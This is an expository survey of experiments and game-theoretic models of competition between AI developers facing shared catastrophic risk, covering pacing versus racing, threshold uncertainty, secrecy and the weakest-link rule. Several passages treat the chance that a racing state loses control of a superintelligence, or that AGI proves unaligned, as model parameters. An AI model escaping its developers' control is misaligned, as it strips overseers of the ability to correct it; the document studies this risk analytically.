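In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) framed their experiment around competition to develop technology. They analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs, each representing a company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize.

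A player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from it. The chance of a setback rose the more often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

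In analyses they had not planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players' choices were correlated with their rivals' choices. When the players were level, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. These correlations come from a short game and do not prove that one player's choice caused the other's, but they fit the common worry that companies cut corners because their competitors do.

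In the experiment, a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, and the players knew the maximum risk in advance, so it does not test cooperation against an unknown danger threshold. No published experiment appears to combine an AI race with a shared catastrophe whose threshold is uncertain.

### From the laboratory to AI developers

Most of these results come from students, but Hurlstone and colleagues recruited 750 British adults online for their 2026 warning experiment. *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* reports a field experiment with 256 Colombian fishers, who caught less in a fishing game with a threshold than in one without. These studies make it less likely that the findings apply only to students, but fishers and online volunteers decide only for themselves, while the head of an AI company has to answer to investors and a government has to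 consider voters and its armed forces.

The stakes were also small. Players in the chip game could lose about €15, and those in the online experiment earned an average of £18.73. Games with such small stakes cannot show whether people facing a real catastrophe would be far more careful or would refuse to believe in it.

In the threshold games, a player who contributed less kept some money but did not get ahead of anyone. The prize for being first in AI would probably make cooperation harder than it was in the laboratory.

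The players also knew much more about their situation than AI developers do. They knew that a threshold existed and what range it lay in, and in most versions they knew the odds. Even in the ambiguity experiment, the players knew the threshold could not be higher than €240, and after every round they saw exactly what each of the others had paid.

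## Formal models of AI developers who share a risk of disaster

Models of AI races add the rivalry that the threshold games lack. In an early one, *Racing to the precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each competitor has some ability and can sacrifice part of it for safety. The competitor with the most ability left always wins, and a disaster is more likely the less the winner sacrificed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, makes winning partly a matter of chance. In both models the competitors choose only once, so they cannot respond to each other's choices.

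### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. The safety threshold rises at a constant fraction g of full speed. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face the same hazard rate for a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

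Developing at full speed raises a firm's profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Development costs nothing, and both firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Suppose both firms start exactly at the safety threshold. If they pace, they advance together at the speed of safety, so their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. If they race, their profits grow at α − β, but a disaster could end them at any time. With a constant hazard rate λ, the two paths have these expected values, as multiples of a firm's present yearly profit:

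pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the yearly danger the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. If the hazard rises as development gets further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would make racing worth the same. Below this cutoff, pacing cannot last. A firm that races forever earns at least the joint racing payoff whatever its rival does, because the rival can never overtake it.

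A second cutoff determines whether permanent racing is an equilibrium. When one firm is slightly ahead, at the safety threshold, and its rival always races, the leader can avoid the hazard λ for a short time by pacing before it races again. But this delays its progress, which lowers all its later profits in proportion to (1 − g)α. Once the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader does better by slowing down alone, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

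The table shows how the result depends on the speed of safety progress. It uses the proportions of one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, converted here to yearly rates of 20 percent for α, 10 percent for β, 30 percent for r and a constant 9 percent for the hazard.

| Speed of safety (g) | Pacing is an equilibrium from | Racing is an equilibrium up to | Result with a 9% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 19% | Only racing |
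| 0.5 | 5% | 10% | Both |
| 0.6 | 4% | 8% | Only pacing |

The hazard is the same in every row. Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms that keep to its speed give up less growth.

In the middle row, pacing is worth 4.00 times a firm's present yearly profit and racing 3.45 times. Both firms would prefer to pace, but each needs to expect the other to do so. Suppose the leader is one year of full-speed development ahead. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 3.40, slightly less than the 3.45 from racing immediately. If the rival instead starts pacing at that point, the leader gets 3.70.

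In the top row, the firms face no dilemma, since both earn more by racing than by pacing. People who would suffer from a disaster without sharing in the profits might still prefer that the firms pace.

Pacing also depends on starting early enough. Firms already far above the safety threshold would have to pause for a long time while still exposed to the hazard, so they may prefer to keep racing. With the middle row's numbers, two equally capable firms will wait for safety to catch up only if they are above the threshold by less than about seven and a half months of full-speed development.

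### What rivals know about each other

These results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and deploy them after a lag. In this version, only deployed models bring profit or danger, and a rival's progress stays hidden until deployment. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that its rival can never close, because the rival's development speed is capped.

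When the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the rates from the middle row of the table, the longest lag that permits pacing is about six years if the hazard is 9 percent, but about five months if it is 5.5 percent. With a longer lag, the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten or remove the lag.

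Knowing more about a rival can also make a race more dangerous. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states have different research capabilities, and each decides how much performance to give up for safety. The state with higher performance after this tradeoff is more likely to win, and the winner's investment in safety determines the chance of disaster. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead in performance affects the chance of winning. When decisiveness is zero, both states are equally likely to win, and when it is infinite, even the smallest lead guarantees a win.

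If capabilities are public, states have little reason to sacrifice safety when the gap between them is wide, because doing so would hardly change who wins, but they have a strong reason when the gap is narrow. The leader's investment in safety ranges from zero to one. Enmity, which measures how much a state minds its rival winning, also has a maximum of one. In the infinitely decisive case, the leader's investment in safety equals the gap in capability divided by the states' enmity, capped at one. With an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.9 makes the winner perfectly safe, while a gap of 0.09 leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster.

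If each state knows only its own capability, a weak state cuts corners because it fears it is behind. For one set of parameters, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Decisiveness is how much a performance lead raises the chance of winning; at 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance. The race is at least as safe when the states don't know even their own capabilities, since neither can tell whether cutting corners would help. The race becomes more dangerous if the loser's technology can also cause harm, because each state then relies partly on the other's investment in safety.

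Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s, the United States greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles and built up its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. When the launch of Sputnik showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, the United States sped up its satellite programme and launched its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because they were chosen as illustrations.

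The two models disagree about openness mainly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to what they see. If one firm breaks an understanding to go slowly, the other can start racing too, and that threat discourages cheating. States in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues choose only once, so learning that a rival is close just raises the reward for cutting corners. Publishing AI capabilities is therefore most likely to help when developers have an arrangement to protect and can respond quickly to violations. Without such an arrangement, it could intensify a close race. Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when two states are nearly level.

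### A rival who will deploy anyway

Even a developer that takes the danger seriously may speed up if it thinks its rival will deploy a dangerous system regardless. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two competitors who can each deploy AGI first or let the other do so. V is the value of a successful AGI and I is the cost of deploying it. The follower receives a share S of the value. With probability π, the AGI is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers intend. Otherwise both competitors suffer a loss D. The expected payoffs are

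leading: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

following: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a competitor compares them. For example, suppose V is 10, I is 1, S is zero and the AGI has an even chance of being aligned. If D is 20, leading is worth −6 and following is worth −10. If D is 200, the payoffs are −96 and −100. Leading is better by 4 in both cases, even though it has a negative expected value.

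With the same cost and odds, a competitor prefers to lead whenever V is above 2. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V is above 22 when D is 20, or above 202 when D is 200. Tan calls the range between 2 and the higher threshold the "suicide region", and a worse disaster makes it wider. Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race, since the winner would still take nearly everything.

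In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, which would be worth zero to both competitors in the example. If holding back could persuade the rival to hold back too, D would matter again. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries can choose restraint, which is why a large enough loss makes restraint stable. Tan replies that their model describes the situation before a race begins, whereas a competitor already in a race has to assume that its opponent will continue. Whether that is true of a particular race is a factual question. If it is true, learning exactly where the danger threshold is would not be enough to stop either competitor.

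Tan proposes making the first developer to deploy liable for the harm, or sharing the prize with the follower. In the example where D is 20, the competitors no longer deploy at an expected loss once the follower receives about 48 percent of the prize's value, because being first then brings little advantage.

### Three labs and a commercial prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) numerically models a race between three AI companies. The race covers a "takeoff period" that starts with AI that automates software engineering and ends with AI that surpasses top human experts at almost everything.

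Gan follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in dividing the danger into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from keeping an existing model in use, so it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model that nobody understands yet, so it builds up with each gain in capability. Slower development involves the same number of steps but adds months of state hazard. A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues as long as existing models stay in use.

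Slowing down therefore reduces risk only if people use the extra time to learn how to make AI safer. Gan assumes that safety research reduces both hazards at every later level of capability. At the labs' usual level of effort, a year of research cuts them by almost two thirds. In the model, neither racing labs nor a coordinated industry would slow down without this learning.

Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A lab one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are tied. If any lab causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything.

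Gan compares how much each extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough, because their only loss is from waiting another month. A racing lab requires 8.25 percent. Of this, 0.25 again offsets the loss from waiting, 0.5 arises because the lab ignores the harm its speed could do to the other two, and 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

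| What the labs do | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| All follow the best common rule that delays them by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All follow the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

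If only one lab adopts the 0.06 percent share, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop only 27 percent as large as the common rule achieves. A voluntary promise by all three labs to follow the common rule would not hold either, since each would gain by speeding up again.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from arriving early. The audits could reduce risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But the labs would also race harder, spending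 75 percent on capability research instead of 50. With a 25 percent safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

If each lab immediately published all its capability research, none could get ahead, so labs would also slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, and foreign competitors can also read what they publish.

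### What the calibration can establish

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. The same example supplied the number of companies and an estimate that strict regulation would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. Gan also assumed, among other things, that computing power doubles every six months, that half of the hazard at full speed is state hazard, and that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. Gan fitted the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend exactly 50 percent on capability research.

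The model's results therefore follow from these inputs, including how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race. They do not show that the contest is that strong, or that a common rule would reduce anyone's actual risk to 6 percent.

The conclusion that labs race faster than they would under a common rule depends much less on the model's inputs than any of the probabilities does. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the best common rule still reduces it to about 4 percent, so coordination lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that chance is below about 12 percent, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the labs choose the assumed 50 percent share.

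The effectiveness of safety research is especially important, and nobody has measured how much such research reduces hazard. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap each company's monthly risk at close to 1 percent and to delay development by no more than a year. In Gan's calibration, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so its hazard has to halve almost six times. This takes 17.2 months if all computing power is devoted to safety. The regulator has 30 months, the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises, however the computing power is divided.

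### Known boundaries, smooth hazards and an unknown threshold

None of the models so far includes threshold uncertainty as the climate experiments did. The model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes close. Two firms again compete for profits, but the danger comes only from advancing the more capable firm's technology, so the danger ends when both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that this is mathematically the same as a disaster that strikes when the technology crosses an unknown threshold.

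| Model | Where the danger begins | Does it continue if everyone stops? |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | At a known safety threshold that rises over time | Yes, until safety catches up |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | At an unknown level of technology, with known odds | No |
| Gan | Nowhere in particular, since the hazard rises smoothly with capability | Yes, but it falls as safety research continues |
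| Emery-Xu and colleagues | At no particular capability, since the risk depends on investment in safety | Does not arise, as the states choose once |
| Tan | At deployment, with a risk that falls as safety research continues | No, if nobody has deployed |

The word "threshold" can be misleading here. Roussel and colleagues, for instance, use "catastrophic threshold" to mean how severe a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause.

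In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm compares the proportional gain in profit from a little more development with the chance of that development crossing the danger threshold. Suppose another month of development raises a firm's profit by 5 percent, a month of development by its rival lowers it by 2.5 percent, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 40 months of progress. The chance of hitting it in the first month is 2.5 percent, which is too low to stop either firm. After 20 months without a disaster, only 20 possible months remain, so the chance for the next month has risen to 5 percent and both firms stop. By then they have run a 50 percent risk of disaster. If they had decided jointly, they would have counted the harm to each other's profits and stopped at the start.

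With a range of 80 months, the firms continue for 60 months and run a 75 percent risk of disaster. With a range of 20 months or less, they stop immediately. This resembles the dividing line in the Barrett–Dannenberg model, where a loss equal to the gain from 20 months of racing also allowed a range of at most 20 months. Unlike in that model, these firms learn from surviving. Each safe step narrows the range, so they eventually stop unless disaster happens first.

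The calculation assumes that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If firms find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster. Faster detection removes these equilibria, but each firm may still wait for the other to stop first. If trust is so low that each firm thinks its rival is likely to be irrational and never stop, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. Better detection can then temporarily make things worse, because it reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop.

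*Racing to Ruin* also relies on the assumption that the danger ends when development stops. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) makes the same assumption in a model of a single decision-maker drawing down a natural resource that collapses at an unknown level. The decision-maker risks collapse, and learns more about the level that triggers it, only when reserves reach a new low. If AI has substantial state hazard, stopping at a level that has been safe so far doesn't remove the danger, and a few months without disaster at that level are weak evidence that it is safe.

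The firms in *Racing to Ruin* also agree on how likely the threshold is to lie at any given level. Real developers disagree about this, and none of these models covers competition between a firm that expects the threshold to be close and one that thinks it is far away.

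## Where the climate games and AI competition differ

The race models change several features of the climate games at once, so it is hard to tell how much each change matters. A small example with invented numbers makes it possible to vary them one at a time. Three equally advanced developers would each lose 100 in a catastrophe. A developer gains 5 by getting one step ahead of the others. The catastrophe happens as soon as any developer reaches the danger threshold, which is equally likely to be at each of the next 10 steps.

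A developer that takes the next step alone has a one-in-ten chance of causing the catastrophe. Its expected loss is 10, twice its gain, so it holds back. If the threshold could lie at any of the next 40 steps, the developer's expected loss from the same step is only 2.5, half its gain, so it advances, even though the three developers' combined expected loss is 7.5.

| Steps over which the threshold could lie | Expected loss to the developer that advances | Its net result | Net result for all three |
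|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −5 | −25 |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | −10 |
| 40 | 2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| 80 | 1.25 | +3.75 | +1.25 |

The dividing line here is 20 steps, the loss of 100 divided by the gain of 5. The developers' combined loss is 300, so the group would do best to hold back whenever the range is narrower than 60 steps. Between 20 and 60 steps, each developer has a reason not to hold back, even though this leaves the group worse off. The table leaves out everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

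### One developer can be enough

In the chip game, the danger depends on the group's total, so one player can make up for another's shortfall, whereas in the example above it depends only on the most advanced developer. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules for combining individual efforts into a public good. Under the summation rule only the total counts, and under the best-shot rule only the largest contribution counts. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. For example, if each landowner on a low-lying island builds a stretch of dike, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch.

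Restraint in AI follows the weakest-link rule if a single system can cause the catastrophe, because the developer that holds back least determines how far the technology goes. Hirshleifer found that people provide too little of a public good under all three rules, but the shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and larger under best-shot. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same order in experiments where players moved in turn. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can free-ride on others' contributions. If two of three developers hold back, the third knows that its next step decides whether anyone risks crossing the threshold.

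This makes cooperation easier among parties who all want it, but one party that doesn't is enough to end it. Suppose one of the three developers values a step at 12 instead of 5. With a range of 10 steps, it gains 12 and loses 10, so it advances, and the other two get nothing for their restraint. Under the weakest-link rule, cooperation lasts only if the threshold uncertainty is small enough that even the least cautious member holds back. This fits the results of the Vienna experiment in which every player had to reach the threshold individually. Groups in that experiment rarely succeeded once the threshold was uncertain.

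The weakest-link rule also means that once one developer has taken a step, a second can take the same step without adding any danger. All three advancing together is therefore an equilibrium, even with a range of 10 steps. If the danger depended on the total number of steps instead, each further step would add another 10 percent risk, and a developer would still hold back after a rival had advanced.

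The danger might also depend on the least careful developer, which may not be the most capable. A company behind the leaders could have weak safeguards or poor security. Cooperation would then be harder, because an agreement would have to include every developer capable of causing the catastrophe.

### A prize for being ahead

An AI developer that continues may win customers, investment or military advantage, which makes cooperation harder than in the chip game. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, describes an imbalance in which a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while society at large benefits. In the example, raising the value of a step ahead from 5 to 20 lowers the dividing line from 20 steps to 5.

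Part of the prize comes at rivals' expense, so developers also have a defensive reason to advance. A player who contributes alone in the chip game loses only money, whereas a developer that holds back alone may lose its customers and its best researchers. In July 2026, the Chinese news site Ifeng relayed an Axios report about a petition by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, who wanted an international way to limit the speed of development. The signatories said competitive pressure was too intense for any company to slow down by itself.

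Rivals can also try to hold each other back by force, which no player in the climate games could do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

### Few players, but unequal ones

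Having few players makes cooperation easier. With three developers, each ignores two thirds of the loss it might cause, and its interests conflict with the group's when the range is between 20 and 60 steps. With ten such developers, each would ignore nine tenths of the loss, and the conflict would extend to 200 steps. Members of a small group can also negotiate with and watch each other more easily than the nearly 200 countries in climate talks can.

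The number of players depends on the danger. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, points out that a handful of states hold nuclear weapons, in known places and under a chain of command, but that most AI risk is not confined in this way. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models, Chinese models went from a small share of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. This matters most for dangers that come from widespread use. If the danger comes from training the most capable systems, agreement is still needed only among the few companies that can afford to train them.

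Those companies and their governments are not equals, and inequality can destabilize a joint pause that would otherwise be stable. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races to superintelligence and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of it. Suppose the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. Under their formulas, a joint pause between two evenly matched states is then stable if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

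If one state has enough of a lead to win 88 percent of the time when both choose the same policy, it will pause once the cost exceeds about 1.4, even if its rival races. But the state behind will keep racing against a paused leader until the cost exceeds about 3.6, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Between those two costs, the leader pauses and the other state races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". In the AI race experiment, players who were behind also tended to choose the unsafe option more often.

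States may also differ in what they stand to gain or lose. Abraham and colleagues note that one country might gain more than another from being first, or be better able to push the risks onto others. Under the weakest-link rule, whether restraint lasts depends on the country with the most to gain and the least to lose.

### Hidden capabilities

After each round of the repeated climate games, players saw what everyone had paid. AI companies, however, can develop and use a model for months before rivals learn what it can do. The repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' game can be used to measure how much this delay matters. In that game, two countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. AGI may arrive in any round, which ends the game.

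If speed makes no difference to the countries' returns before AGI, restraint is an equilibrium when

c > (chance that AGI arrives during the round) × (gain from accelerating alone).

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with c at 1 and a gain of 2 from accelerating alone, the threat of retaliation therefore allows the two countries to cooperate if the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below 50 percent. A round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. Secrecy makes each round longer, so a country that cheats is more likely to reach AGI before its rival reacts.

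*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the same problem as a question of who wins after an agreement breaks down. The first state to defect may have only about an even chance of winning the resulting race if others detect the violation quickly, but a much higher chance if they detect it slowly. Suppose winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and both losing and catastrophe are worth nothing. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, defecting is worth 0.8 with an even chance of winning and 1.44 with a 90 percent chance.

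Hidden capabilities generally make cooperation harder. The exception is a race with no agreement, where some models predict that competitors will take more safety risks if they know the race is close.

### A danger threshold that can move

Players in the climate games could not change the threshold. AI developers may be able to raise it through safety research, and society may be able to raise it by strengthening its defences, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities before attackers find them. A pause could therefore allow time to raise the threshold, as well as avoiding the next step. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain.

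However, moving the threshold doesn't necessarily change developers' incentives once they reach the uncertain range. If safety work moves the whole 40-step range five steps further away, the developers can take five safe steps. At the sixth, they face the same choice as before, because the expected loss depends on the width of the range, not on where it starts.

Safety progress of unknown size can even make restraint less stable. Suppose the threshold could lie at any of 10 steps, so the three developers hold back. Safety researchers then raise it by an amount equally likely to be anything from zero to 30 steps. The new range covers 40 steps, and the chance of catastrophe at any one of them is at most about 3.3 percent. A developer's expected loss from taking a step is now at most 3.3, which is less than its gain of 5, so it advances, even though the group's expected loss in the middle of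 the range is 10. Each step is safer than it was, but the developers would benefit more if the researchers could also tell them how much safer.

*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) takes this concern further by comparing AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher before she falls and hurts herself more. If AI systems will eventually fail anyway, and failures of more powerful systems are worse, then a safety measure that only postpones the failure does harm. The argument does not apply if safety work can prevent the failure, or if developers use it to make their present systems safer rather than to build more powerful ones.

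Safety research also has a free-rider problem. If everybody can copy a method that one laboratory finds, one success is enough. Hirshleifer calls this the best-shot rule, and of the rules he compares, it leads to the largest shortfall in provision of the public good. Research that can move the danger threshold makes cooperation easier overall only if somebody funds it and developers don't use up all the extra room it creates.

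### Disagreement about whether the danger is real

The experimenters told players in the climate games that missing the threshold would lead to a catastrophe. AI developers and governments have no such assurance, which makes cooperation much harder. Suppose one of the three developers in the example thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the next 10 steps contain any danger threshold. Its expected loss from a step falls from 10 to 3.3, so it advances. Because of the weakest-link rule, the other two cannot compensate.

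Warnings do little to settle the disagreement when the people giving them might benefit from being believed. In September 2026, TechRadar reported in *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* that China had called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic". Fudenberg and Koh mention Western critics who suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established companies.

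*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, argues that time is less likely to resolve the disagreement in AI. As people overfish a sea, the damage becomes visible and the reward for overfishing shrinks. AI capability does not run out with use, a developer's safety failures may be invisible to its rivals, and the first to succeed may end the contest. The post attributes this last assumption to the most pessimistic models. But companies now release new models several times a year, so they can respond to each other before any step that ends the contest.

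### Which game is it?

Disagreements about whether AI developers can cooperate often stem from different views of which game the developers are playing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be unstable because falling months behind could be permanent. The commentator Hunter Ash argued that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because countries can build them without using them, whereas building AGI and using it are the same act. Ash therefore thought a country would give up the race only if it considered disaster much more likely than not.

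*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* responds that this would be true only if disaster were no worse than winning is good. If disaster is 99 times as bad, a 1 percent chance of it is enough to make the race a stag hunt. The harm from losing to a rival does not affect that probability, but it does affect how much the two sides must trust each other. Suppose winning is worth 1, disaster is worth -9 and the winner has a 20 percent chance of losing control. If losing to a rival is worth -1, a side does better to pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause too. If losing is worth -3, that figure rises to 62 percent. The essay is therefore right about the type of game, but Ash's worry still explains why a stag hunt could end in a race.

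Despite its title, the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues agrees with the essay that the race can be either game, depending on how the expected loss compares with the gain. Both also assume that one racer creates as much danger as two. Relaxing that assumption produces two more games. In the table, c is the loss to each country when the first accelerates, and k is the further loss when the second does too. The gain from accelerating remains 2.

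| c | k | Game | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both accelerate |
| 4 | 0 | Stag hunt | Both hold back, or both accelerate |
| 1 | 4 | Chicken | One accelerates and the other holds back |
| 4 | 4 | Harmony | Both hold back |

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. With the numbers in the third row, a country that accelerates alone gets 7 and its rival gets 3, but if both accelerate they get 1 each. Each country therefore wants to commit to racing before the other does. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic within their model, where it requires, among other things, that the slower country is more likely to be first. But they list several possibilities they left out, including that the danger grows when a second country races.

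The size of k depends on what causes the catastrophe. If only the most capable system matters, k is close to zero, and the race is either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If each careless developer adds a similar risk of its own, k is about as large as c, so a large enough danger makes holding back the best choice whatever the rival does. The essay reaches the same conclusion for when the loser's AI can also cause disaster. If the main danger is a war between two racing powers, k could be much larger than c, and the race is better described as chicken.

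Most of the published dispute is about c and the prize. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing, a decisive military advantage for the winner, also implies a high risk of great-power war and loss of control. They conclude that the race is a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish racer. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The blog post on climate change calls AI a permanent prisoner's dilemma but concedes that this holds only while both players believe they can race and keep control of what they build.

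People who agree on the total danger can still disagree about which game developers are playing, because developers decide on one model at a time. Suppose a race has 40 steps and an even chance of ending in disaster, and the payoffs are 1 for winning, −1 for losing and, again, −9 for disaster. As a single decision, racing alone has an expected value of −4, so the race is a stag hunt. But one step adds only 1.25 percentage points to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of about 0.11. If a one-step lead raises a developer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, it is worth about 0.2 after allowing for the even chance of disaster. The developer then has a reason to take each step, even though it would prefer that nobody raced. This problem would disappear if a one-step lead brought only a fortieth of the prize.

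### What carries over from the climate games

The mechanism behind the climate finding also applies to AI, because wider threshold uncertainty makes each step seem less risky to the developer that takes it. None of the differences removes the temptation to take that step, and a prize for being ahead strengthens it. AI developers, like groups in the laboratory games, can therefore name a common target and still miss it.

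The exact point where cooperation broke down does not carry over to AI competition, because it came from the payoffs in the chip game. Knowing the danger threshold may also work less well for AI developers than it did in Magdeburg. In the three-developer example, a developer that knows the next step is fatal would lose 100 to gain 5, so it would stop. For the same to happen in reality, every developer able to take that step would have to believe the finding, expect to bear enough of the loss itself, and know how close its own systems were to the threshold.

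Partial agreements are also less useful for AI than for the climate. A climate treaty that covers most of the world's emissions still reduces warming. An agreement among most AI developers can slow the approach to the danger threshold, but if one system is enough to cause a catastrophe, a capable developer outside the agreement could still cross that threshold alone.

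## Evidence on whether AI danger has a sharp threshold

AI may have no sharp danger threshold like those in the climate games. Harm might jump at some level of capability or rise steadily, and the pattern might differ between kinds of harm. The evidence is easy to misread because people often confuse three curves. The first shows how capable models become as developers add inputs such as computing power and data. The second shows how capability changes over time. The third shows how much harm to expect from models of a given capability, and a danger threshold would be a steep section of that curve.

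AI capability can rise smoothly with inputs but jump over time, and harm can jump with capability. For example, a model's skill at breaking into computers might improve steadily with computing power. That skill could still leap ahead within a month if a company suddenly used ten times as much computing power, and it might do little damage until the model could get into the control systems of a power grid.

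### Capability against inputs

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its average error falls smoothly as developers train it with more computing power. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argued that some abilities improve less smoothly. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² calculations, when their scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³.

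Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested changes. Google's PaLM later passed the test without those changes, by using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations in training.

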